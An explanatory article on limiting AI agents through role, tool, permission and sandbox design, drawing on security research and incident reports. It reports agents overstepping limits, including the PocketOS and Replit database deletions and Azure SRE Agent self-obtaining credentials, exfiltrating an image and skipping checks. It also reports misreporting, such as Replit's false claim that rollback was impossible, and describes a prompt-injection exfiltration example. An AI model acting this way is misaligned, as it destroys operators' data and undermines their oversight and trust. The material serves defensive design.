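# Running an AI agent as a bounded unit of execution: role, tools, permissions and isolated runtime

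## What it means to run an agent as a bounded unit

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in and produces text. A tool is an operation that other software carries out when the model calls it, such as reading a file, searching the web or issuing a refund. People use agents to write code, answer customers, manage cloud servers and gather research.

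Running an AI agent as a bounded unit of execution means that the operator defines its role, chooses its tools, writes down its permissions and prepares an isolated environment before the model starts. Many people instead start an agent as an open-ended chat session under their own account, which gives it their files, logins and network connection. The practical difference is where in the agent's loop something other than the model can block an action.

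### One tool call, stage by stage

A model on its own changes nothing in the world. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, offers the tools and passes on tool calls. It has a large effect on what the agent achieves. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a 50-task coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

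Suppose a research agent is assigned to compare battery prices. It has no email tool, but it can open web pages, and one page contains a hidden line instructing AI readers to send their notes to an outside site. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions. Even without email, the agent could send its notes by opening a page on the attacker's site with the notes added to the end of the web address.

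Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop for the Claude models that offers several chances to stop this. The harness first sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a schema that describes its inputs. If an operator leaves a tool off the list, the harness has nothing to run even if the model calls that tool. That doesn't help here, since a research agent needs to open pages.

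The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that gives the tool's name and its inputs. Here the inputs are the attacker's address and the notes as an attachment. The tool has not run yet. Whether the model writes such a request depends on its training and instructions, and a recent model would usually ignore the hidden line.

The harness now has the request. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permissions, policy rules, input validation and human approval as checks that fit at this point. A policy gate is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. A gate with a list of approved sites would refuse this call.

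A call that passes the gate goes to the runtime, the computing environment where the agent's commands and code execute. The runtime is a sandbox if outside software restricts its access to files, the network and other processes. Sandboxes are useful when the request doesn't show what a call will do. For example, a gate may allow "run this script" when nothing in the request shows that the script opens a network connection. The University of Vermont's August 2026 guidance on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code makes the same distinction between permission checks and sandboxing. The agent program checks the permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on a command and every process it starts, whatever they do.

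The harness then adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit. The hidden line came in through returned text one turn earlier, so it is useful for the harness to inspect results here too.

Some tools, such as web search and code execution, are an exception because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. The call has usually finished before the customer's software sees it, so a gate in the customer's harness can't refuse it. The operator has to set any limits when enabling the tool.

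### Two ways to run the same agent

Claude Code, in its basic form, is an example of the chat session. It runs on a developer's own machine, with access to the file system, the command line and the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it launched with the simplest possible defence, which let it read freely but required it to ask before writing, running a command or using the network. The main safeguard is the person who answers these requests. This is weaker than an enforced boundary. The Claude Code documentation warns that the boundary around the starting folder is only a permission prompt, and that a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Turning on the product's sandbox closes that gap, so the same agent can run with or without an enforced boundary.

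To run an agent as a bounded unit, the operator sets its role, tools, permissions and runtime before the model starts, and software that the model cannot change enforces them. The role is the agent's job, and it sets an upper limit on what the operator will ever grant. The tools are those the model can see and call. The permissions determine which operations tool calls may perform, on which targets, in what amounts and at what times. The runtime is where the tool calls execute. All four apply to a run, which is one execution of the agent on one task, with a start, an end and its own state.

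Gertler and colleagues illustrate their account of the harness with a browser-based research agent. Sorted into the four parts, its specification is short:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Role | Answer the requested research questions from web sources, then stop |
| Tool set | Search the web, open pages, extract text from PDFs, write notes |
| Permission scope | Search and read automatically; get the user's approval before signing in, uploading a file or submitting an external form |
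| Runtime | Sandbox with one project folder and specific web domains; no execution of downloaded files; a time limit |

The same agent also has instructions to prefer primary sources and flag conflicting evidence, but the table omits them because nothing enforces them. Gertler and colleagues describe such guidance as context that the model can see, and say that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. A sentence in the prompt that forbids uploads may well help, for example, but it isn't part of the boundary. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies the distinction to roles. The role's text only states the limits, and the platform enforces them. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes a more formal approach, in which every run would get a signed, machine-readable file listing its authorised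 targets, prohibited destinations, permitted classes of data, allowed actions and expiry.

Permission scope and runtime should be described separately because, as Gertler and colleagues point out, they fail independently. A correctly isolated process can still destroy the files in its own folder, and even the most cautious approval policy can't contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. An operator who describes both as "the security layer" can't tell which failure the agent is exposed to.

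The requirement that the model cannot change the enforcing software is harder to meet than it sounds because coding agents now write parts of their own harness. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then switches off the approval that governed that tool. Each step might look like maintenance. A specification doesn't really limit an agent that can edit the files where it is stored.

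Many setups fall between the two designs. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness for agents embedded in other software. The harness has presets ranging from read-only access, through project file edits with a confirmation prompt for broad commands, to full access with checks on high-risk actions. A developer who opens a chat session in read-only mode inside a sandbox already has most of a bounded unit.

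### Why limit the agent from outside

Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A faulty step is a tool call that the agent should not have made, whether because of an error, bad instructions or an attack. The blast radius of a faulty step or run is the most damage it could do with the access it has. If *p* is the chance that a run goes wrong and *B* is its blast radius, the expected loss per run is at most *p* × *B*.

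Training and prompts work well on *p*. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 (since succeeded by stronger models) got through about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted each time, the figure was 5–6%. Honest mistakes accumulate in much the same way. If one tool call in 10,000 is faulty and a run makes 200 calls, about 2% of runs contain a faulty step. An operator with 1,000 runs a week would have about 20 such runs.

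Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that training cannot guarantee that *p* is zero, because the model's behaviour is probabilistic. If a guard correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can search methodically for the 1% of cases where it fails. Engineers can sometimes prove that conventional software will always apply a policy correctly, but no one can prove this for a language model.

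Meanwhile, *B* has been rising. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. If the chance of failure falls tenfold while access grows tenfold, the overall risk stays the same.

Limits outside the model reduce *B* directly and, unlike training, still hold when *p* = 1. An agent restricted to one folder and three websites can reach nothing else, even if an attacker has completely taken over the model's reasoning. The operator doesn't need to predict whether the trouble will come from a misreading, a careless user or a planted instruction.

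In *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agent safety, argues for putting agents in a "box", a strong, deterministic and exact layer of control outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. In the cloud version, the runtime blocks all network traffic except to a gateway, which holds the tools and their rules. People want agents because they can handle cases nobody planned for, where a traditional workflow would break on one changed data format. Safety methods that act inside the agent restrict this flexibility and so make the agent less useful. The box restricts only the agent's effects, and an operator can be certain, for example, that no refund exceeds a set amount, whatever the model has read.

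Brooker grants that steering the model, prompting it carefully and managing its context all "help a lot" with success rate and cost, and claims only that they are insufficient for safety. An operator who built a good box around the agent but neglected the prompt would have a harmless agent that often failed at its job.

All this is reasoned from how the systems work and hasn't been tested by experiment, and Brooker's employer sells the kind of gateway that the post describes. The reasoning seems sound regardless of the product, but it assumes that the agent can't bypass the box and that the box's rules correctly identify harmful actions. Any damage the agent can do with permitted actions stays inside *B*.

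### Older ideas behind the argument

Computer scientists worked out most of this decades ago, for programs that users had reason not to trust fully.

The principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which states that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also noted that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. National cyber agencies now apply the principle to agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that an agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce, and recommends never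 granting broad or unrestricted access.

Confining a program means preventing it from leaking data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it passed nothing to anyone but the customer. Lampson observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes when the program runs, rather than an intrinsic property of the program. It therefore suits a model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. A confined program must also keep no memory between calls. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, similarly propose using a fresh agent for each task and discarding it at the end, so that an injected instruction cannot carry over to the next task.

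Lampson acknowledged that total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, is sufficient for confinement but "quite impractical". Information can also leak through the size of the bill for the service or the load on the machine. Confinement doesn't address a program that fails to perform as advertised, and Lampson saw no general technical solution to that problem short of certifying the program. An agent that does the wrong thing with access it properly holds presents the same problem.

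A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a person who isn't authorized to do it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept a statistics file. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The system allowed this because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy doesn't say the user meant harm. The compiler served "two masters", with authority from each, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a token for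 the billing file, and had none.

An agent with broad access is a deputy of this kind, and it is harder to fix. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), calls language models "inherently confusable". A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it can't keep instructions apart from data as a database can. A good way to estimate the blast radius is therefore to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has, and to ask what the worst outcome would be. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a procurement agent has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

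### When a chat session is good enough

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. The permissions an agent needs depend on what the user asks for, which the developer can't know beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a user tells to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent should be allowed only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. Resetting the agent is secure but discards its context. Adjusting the permissions midway keeps the context, which may already hold untrusted text. A chat session has the advantage of avoiding this problem, because it grants every permission at the start. It also takes no setup, and the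 user can change direction at any time.

Tight limits also rule out useful work. On Anthropic's chat website, Claude runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's own files. Anthropic describes the potential damage as minimal, but says "so is the ceiling on what Claude can do". A coding agent that couldn't reach the developer's files and command line would be of little use.

Supervision can also work if the supervisor is competent. Anthropic considers approval prompts workable for Claude Code only because the typical user is a developer who can read a command and already runs untrusted packages several times a week. The company didn't expect users of Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, to judge a command that finds and deletes files by pattern, so it put the work inside a virtual machine. Even experts grow careless after enough prompts. The chat session is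 a reasonable choice for a developer who is exploring an unfamiliar problem, reads each command, and has nothing irreplaceable on the machine. It is a poor choice when the agent runs unattended, or when the account it inherits can reach customer records, payments or live systems.

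## How ordinary agent errors have caused damage

Agents have wiped live databases with no attacker involved. In the best documented cases, the agent was doing a routine job, ran into an obstacle, and got around it with access nobody had meant it to use. Each case had a gap in the agent's role, tools, permissions or runtime. In some, there was also no way to undo the agent's actions.

### PocketOS, April 2026

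PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day, while the data was still missing, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the version of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts disagree about who was to blame but agree almost entirely on the order of events.

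On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS had the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a login it was using didn't match the system it was trying to reach, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a cloud storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed an API token, which works as a password for software, to delete a volume. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway one request containing the token and the volume's ID, and Railway's system immediately deleted the volume. This erased the live production database that customers depended on, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. Crane says the whole incident took nine seconds.

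The newest backup Crane could still access was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The token could delete storage because Railway limits its tokens by place, not by type of action. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, an account token covers everything the user may do on Railway, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment (such as staging) within one project. None of them can allow managing domains while blocking storage deletion. Only apps that sign in through OAuth, where the user approves a list of permissions, can be limited by type of action. PocketOS had an account token. Railway's API checked the token and carried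 out the agent's command, as it would have done for a deployment script.

Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful and that he saw no warning of this when he created one. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the setup screens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Both are partly right. The agent couldn't have touched a production volume with a token limited to the staging environment. But if Crane needed to manage domains in production, even the narrowest ordinary token for that would apparently also have allowed the agent to delete production storage.

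The agent also had instructions, in both Cursor's prompt and the project's rules, to avoid destructive actions. One rule banned irreversible commands in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The model received these rules as text, and no software checked the request against them before the agent sent it. The git rule didn't literally cover a web request to a hosting company, though a sensible reader would extend it to deleting a database, and a model usually will. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can block destructive commands, but Crane doesn't explain why they failed to block this one.

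When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. News reports emphasized this "confession", but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. By then the model's context included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question, so the model was likely to generate an apology listing the broken rules, whatever had caused the original call. The request that Railway received is much better evidence, though it shows only what the agent did.

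More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It recovered the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say this took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway keeps a second set of backups offsite in case a data centre fails, and these had survived. PocketOS suffered about two days of disruption but apparently no permanent loss.

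Other customers couldn't count on that, partly because they could reach the offsite backups only through the chief executive. On 13 April a customer had deleted the wrong production volume through the same API while fixing a configuration conflict, and asked for help on Railway's support forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban was told that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. So Railway's support staff knew of the gap 11 days before the PocketOS incident, and it had already affected someone who wasn't described as an agent.

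Railway then closed the gap. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that Railway now keeps volumes for 48 hours after they are deleted through the API too, so that the customer can undo the deletion. Railway also delays deleting the backups. In a later forum thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, reported five failed attempts to delete an old volume. Each time the software reported success but the volume was still there, because Railway was holding it for 48 hours and the message didn't mention this. An agent could easily misread the same message and keep trying other ways to delete the data.

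The new limit also depends on someone noticing the email Railway sends with a link for restoring the volume. If nobody reads it within two days, the data is gone. Railway's *Backups* documentation still lists as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An operator who must not lose a database still needs a copy that neither the agent nor its tokens can reach.

Any of several limits would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS or made it reversible. If the runtime had held only the files for the staging task, the agent would have found no token. A network rule that blocked Railway's API would have stopped the request, and Railway would have refused it if the token had covered only staging. With the 48-hour delay, Crane could have undone the deletion that afternoon. Restricting files and network access can interfere with a coding agent's work, because it often needs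 both, whereas a narrower token takes only a few minutes to create.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service whose agent builds and runs software for its users. Jason Lemkin, a user from the business software community SaaStr, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, but the agent deleted the production database. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates this to 18 July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS incident.

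The freeze was an instruction, and an agent doing development work had access to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted this in a post that LatestLY reproduces, saying it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The main missing limit was therefore in the agent's role. Building and testing an app doesn't require the ability to delete customers' records, and an operator who had limited the role to that work would have kept the development and live databases separate.

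The agent's account of the incident was partly false. It wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which described rollback as covering database changes. A user who had believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Nobody can check that claim, and there's no reason to trust it more than the one about the rollback.

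Replit's changes included automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system, and adding a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them (Fortune, 2025). In October, it also began keeping deleted databases for seven days, with its support staff restoring them on request (Replit, 2025). Both companies thus added a delay before deletion became final, after an agent's actions had shown the need for one.

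Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Four incidents at Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft reports four failures from Azure SRE Agent that were less obvious than a deleted database. The agent investigates and fixes outages in cloud systems (SRE stands for site reliability engineering). Microsoft's engineers describe all four failures as normal behaviour in an environment that allowed the wrong outcome.

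The first incident happened in an early test, when the agent's temporary login to the code-hosting site GitHub expired mid-job. The harness was supposed to supply all logins, but the agent started a new sign-in on its own, prompted a researcher to complete it, and saved the resulting credentials for later use. The researcher went along with it, so having a human involved didn't help. The gap was in the runtime, because Microsoft ran the harness on the same machine as the agent's code, where the agent could inspect the harness and supply logins itself.

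In another test, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, sent the image there, and read the text that came back. The prompt had told it not to send data out, but the network did not block the request. The image was only a test, but with a real alert the agent could have given customer data to a company that nobody had vetted.

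In this case, leaving an image reader off the agent's tool list didn't stop it from reading images, because it could build a substitute by running code and using the internet. If an operator removes a specific tool but leaves a general one in place, the agent may do the same thing less safely. An approved image reader would have made the workaround unnecessary, and blocking unapproved network traffic would have prevented it.

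The third failure involved a password or key that a customer had left in a code repository. The agent found it during an investigation, quoted it in its findings, and stored it in its long-term memory with a note never to use it. Despite the note, the secret now existed in two more places, and nobody had planned to clean up either one when the customer replaced it. No software removed secrets from tool results before the model received them. Using a fresh agent for each task, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would have kept the secret from persisting in memory after the run, but it would still have been in the written findings.

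The fourth error is the hardest to prevent. Microsoft had instructed the agent to shut down certain virtual machines, but only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped and asked. Instead, it relied on a similar-looking case in its memory, in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

The agent was allowed to shut machines down and the command was valid, so neither a stronger sandbox nor a narrower login that still covered the agent's job would have helped. Microsoft had an approval policy, but the command went through a route the policy didn't cover. The missing limit was a permission rule outside the model, applied on every route, that blocked the shutdown until all five checks had passed. Even this rule would protect only against skipped checks, and it would still allow a harmful shutdown if the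 checks were badly chosen.

Microsoft's engineers conclude that if the environment permits something, the agent "will eventually do it", and they have since moved the agent's code into isolated virtual machines, with the controls outside them. Four incidents can't prove a claim that broad, but they do show that a capable agent treats a missing tool or an expired login as a problem to solve, which also makes it useful during an outage. Microsoft doesn't report what the four failures cost or how many runs had no failures.

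### How often this happens

The largest public count comes from Cyera, a data security vendor. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

The research team started with 7,246 records from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online threads where engineers discuss failures. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and sort them into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no attacker.

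Of the 137 cases with visible damage, 65 were deletions, 30 were disruptions of a service or of something physical such as a robotaxi fleet, 23 were hidden corruption such as invented records or faked test results, and 19 were financial. Three separate bills of $47,000 came from agents stuck in loops, one of which made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend. A spending cap would have stopped each of these agents early, but it would have made no difference at PocketOS or Replit.

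These group figures are rough. Together with 59 cases of poor access control and 22 of exposed data, they add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some individual records are unreliable too. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Crane and Railway had both said a month earlier that Railway had recovered it. The AI-generated summary in an OECD tracker entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also records "significant data loss", as early reports did. Counts based on such records repeat the errors in those early reports.

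Even a perfect list of cases would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs there were in total. If agents did a million comparable runs in those years, 188 cases would mean a rate of about one in 5,300, which would worry most operators. With a billion runs, the rate would be about one in 5.3 million, which would be better than many human teams manage.

The number of harmful runs is also uncertain. Cyera acknowledges that its records lean towards incidents "public and dramatic enough to be reported". A company that finds a leaked password can replace it and tell no one, and corruption may go unnoticed. The true number is therefore almost certainly higher than 188, perhaps many times higher.

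The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to businesses adopting coding agents, which seems right. But if the number of runs grew faster than the number of cases, runs became safer on average even as total damage rose. Press interest also grew, which brings more cases to light even if the agents haven't changed.

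Surveys cover a known number of companies, so they can estimate the share that had incidents. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey by the security vendor Trellix of 600 security chiefs at firms with more than 1,000 employees. At 95% of the firms, an AI agent or other autonomous system had some link to an insider incident in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that in April the Cloud Security Alliance, working with the vendor Token Security, put the share of organisations with an agent-related incident at two thirds.

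These surveys count a firm with one trivial incident in ten million runs the same as a firm that lost its database in the first week. The Trellix figures are more useful for comparing causes. Among firms with insider incidents, AI and other autonomous systems accounted for 28% of those incidents on average, while careless or accidental actions by staff and other trusted users accounted for 43%.

The incidents can help an operator find missing limits on *B*, the most damage a run could do, but these numbers can't be used to estimate *p*, the chance that a run goes wrong. The table lists a limit as missing if it would have stopped the faulty step, contained it or made it reversible.

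| Incident | Faulty step | Missing limits |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a production volume while working on staging | Runtime: access to an unrelated file and to Railway's live API. Permission: a token for the whole account. Recovery: immediate deletion, with backups in the same volume |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a production database during a code freeze | Role: a development job that included access to live data. Permission: a freeze that existed only as an instruction |
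| Azure SRE Agent: login | Obtained and stored its own credentials | Runtime: harness and agent code on the same machine |
| Azure SRE Agent: image | Sent a test image to an outside service | Tool: no approved image reader. Runtime: open network access |
| Azure SRE Agent: secret | Copied a customer's secret into findings and memory | Runtime: no removal of secrets from tool results, and memory that outlasted the run |
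| Azure SRE Agent: shutdown | Shut down a virtual machine after three of five checks | Permission: no rule outside the model requiring all five checks |

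## Defining the role and the limits of one run

Before choosing tools or a sandbox, the operator has to decide what one run covers, whose authority it uses, when it ends and what it leaves behind. Two of the incidents above show what can happen when nobody makes these decisions. Replit's agent could reach live customer data from a development job, and Azure SRE Agent found a secret during an investigation and kept it in memory afterwards.

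Suppose a shop has a support agent that looks up orders, answers customers and issues refunds, and a customer writes that order 5512 arrived broken. A run could start with that message and end when the agent replies or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. The reply, any refund and a log would remain, but the run's working files and logins would disappear.

The operator should plan how a run ends as well as how it starts. Access may expire before the agent finishes, as Azure SRE Agent's GitHub login did, so the operator should decide whether the harness renews it or the run stops. A run may also stop halfway through a change. The tianpan.co blog post *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* suggests letting the agent write only to a disposable copy, such as its own branch of the code, with a separate check before anything moves into shared systems. If the run fails, the operator can discard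 the copy. This works for code and documents but not for refunds, which take effect at once.

### How much one run covers

An operator can grant access per role, per user, per task or per tool call. The table shows what the support agent could reach under each choice while it handles order 5512.

| Unit | Access during the run | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Every customer's orders, and refunds on any of them | One list to approve and audit | The list tends to grow |
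| User | Everything the person who started the run may reach | Existing permissions apply, and different people's data stays apart | Most people can reach far more than one task needs |
| Task | Order 5512, and one refund on it | Unrelated records are out of reach | Someone or something must work out the scope each time |
| Tool call | One refund of $40 on order 5512, usable once | The least damage per faulty step | A separate decision before every call |

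The case for roles is mostly administrative. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) point out in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* that an organisation can approve a role's permissions in advance, reuse the role for many agents and log each action against it. But a standing role "drifts toward the union of everything the agent has ever needed" (tianpan.co). Someone adds a permission for an unusual job, and nobody removes it afterwards because something might break.

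The other extreme is to grant permission for each tool call. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a prototype called IntentCap. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create one issue in a named GitHub repository. A language model proposes a short-lived permission to create that issue, and fixed checking software accepts it only if the repository name comes from the user's own request. Hidden text in a PDF can therefore affect the issue's text but not where the agent posts it. The permission expires once the agent uses it.

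IntentCap made no unsafe approvals across 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from four benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and they haven't measured the delay IntentCap adds or tested it against attackers who adapt to it. The delay could matter a lot, since a run with 200 tool calls might need 200 permissions.

Limiting an agent's credentials to its task is a reasonable middle course if the limits are correct. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested five small open models on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with malicious instructions in the text the agent retrieved. After a model read this text, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and submitted it unchanged under several kinds of credential. Between 8.9% and 37.8% of requests did harm under a broad credential, depending on the model, but none did under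 credentials limited to the task. Those limits never blocked a permitted request.

The zero was close to guaranteed, because the experiment counts a request as harmful only if it falls outside the task's scope, and the narrow credentials blocked exactly those requests. The figures for the broad credential are more informative, because they show how often the agent made requests that a narrow scope would have blocked. A stronger model would make fewer of them. Hagverdiyev also wrote every scope by hand, which an operator with thousands of different tasks can't do.

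### The role as upper limit, the task as working limit

Software can work out the scope instead, but it makes more mistakes. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments, each labeled with which of 15 permissions the task needed. A fixed role limit set which permissions each department's agents could have. A small language model, trained on 500 of the descriptions, then read each new task and predicted which permissions it needed. The agent received a permission only if the role allowed it and the model predicted that the task needed it.

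Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so granting all 15 gave an exposure of 31 points. Across the 100 test tasks, the role limit alone reduced average exposure to 22.35 points, 27.9% below the full 31. Adding the task prediction reduced it to 4.85 points, 84.4% below the full 31. Only about half a point of the remaining exposure came from access the task didn't need.

However, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. A person would have to approve the missing access, or the task would fail. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use that included keeping this figure below 10%, and no setting met the standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from 2025, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed at its standard setting, but it granted more unnecessary access. Newer models might do better on both measures. Noyan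 argues that coarse permissions are the larger obstacle, because when a single permission to read databases covers both harmless and confidential tables, no classifier can grant access to only the harmless ones.

In this test, which contained no attacks, task prediction alone cut exposure by 84.2%. The role limit added only 0.2 percentage points, by removing two permissions that the tasks needed. The role limit is useful when the task scope is wrong. Noyan notes that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker had tampered with the task description, whereas the role limit doesn't depend on the description. Even then, Noyan's role limits would leave about 72% of the weighted exposure in place, so an operator who wants a useful backstop needs narrower roles.

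Del Rosario and colleagues recommend the same combination, and CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, supports part of it. A developer can give a finance agent one tool for looking up market data and another for executing trades, then list only the first for a research task, so a planted instruction can't trigger a trade during that task. However, if the developer leaves the task's list undefined, the agent gets all its tools. Granting none by default would be safer.

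### Whose authority a shared agent uses

An agent's role and task don't restrict it enough when many people use it. A junior employee could ask it to do something that the agent's role permits but the employee's own account doesn't, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem again.

Azure SRE Agent serves whole teams, and Microsoft divides its callers into four groups. Readers can watch the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but can't change shared behaviour. Operators can manage the shared parts but can't approve high-privilege actions. Administrators can approve those actions or delegate that authority. Before the model starts reasoning, the caller's group determines the agent's tools, the resources and memory it can reach, the credentials it can use and the actions that need approval.

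Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent may never widen it. Together with the role and task limits, this gives:

permissions of a run = role ∩ caller ∩ task

The symbol ∩ means that the agent may do only what all three allow. If the shop's support role permits refunds up to $500, the employee who starts the run may approve up to $100, and the task concerns order 5512, the agent can refund up to $100 on that order. If a manager who may approve $500 or more started the same agent for that task, it could refund up to $500.

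Microsoft's rule excludes some useful arrangements. A company might want a shared agent so that junior staff can restart a service through a vetted procedure without having permission to restart it themselves. Under the rule, an administrator would have to delegate the restart explicitly, which takes more setup but leaves a record of who allowed it.

Some runs have no caller because an alert or a schedule starts them. The operator has to assign their authority in advance and should keep it low, since nobody is watching. Azure SRE Agent can currently read without approval but needs a person's approval for every change. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and expects the answer to be a mix of both.

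Microsoft gives no figures on how well the caller rule works, but it reports finding an action that was blocked through one tool and still available to the agent through another. The rule protects only the routes where software enforces it.

### What one run leaves for the next

Limits on a run do little if the run can leave instructions for a later run with more authority. Suppose a user who can't change production systems tells a shared agent that a certain server is a spare and safe to shut down. The agent saves this as a fact. A week later, an administrator's run reads the note and shuts the server down using the administrator's permissions. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, since the note may have been true when the agent saved it. Azure SRE Agent likewise relied on a remembered case when it mistakenly shut down a virtual machine.

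Memory here includes anything a later run loads. Anthropic lists product memory, project instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents, and says this part of an agent's context keeps growing. If an attacker gets an instruction into any of them, the agent reloads it every time it starts. Deleting the chat history therefore doesn't help much if the next run opens the same folder.

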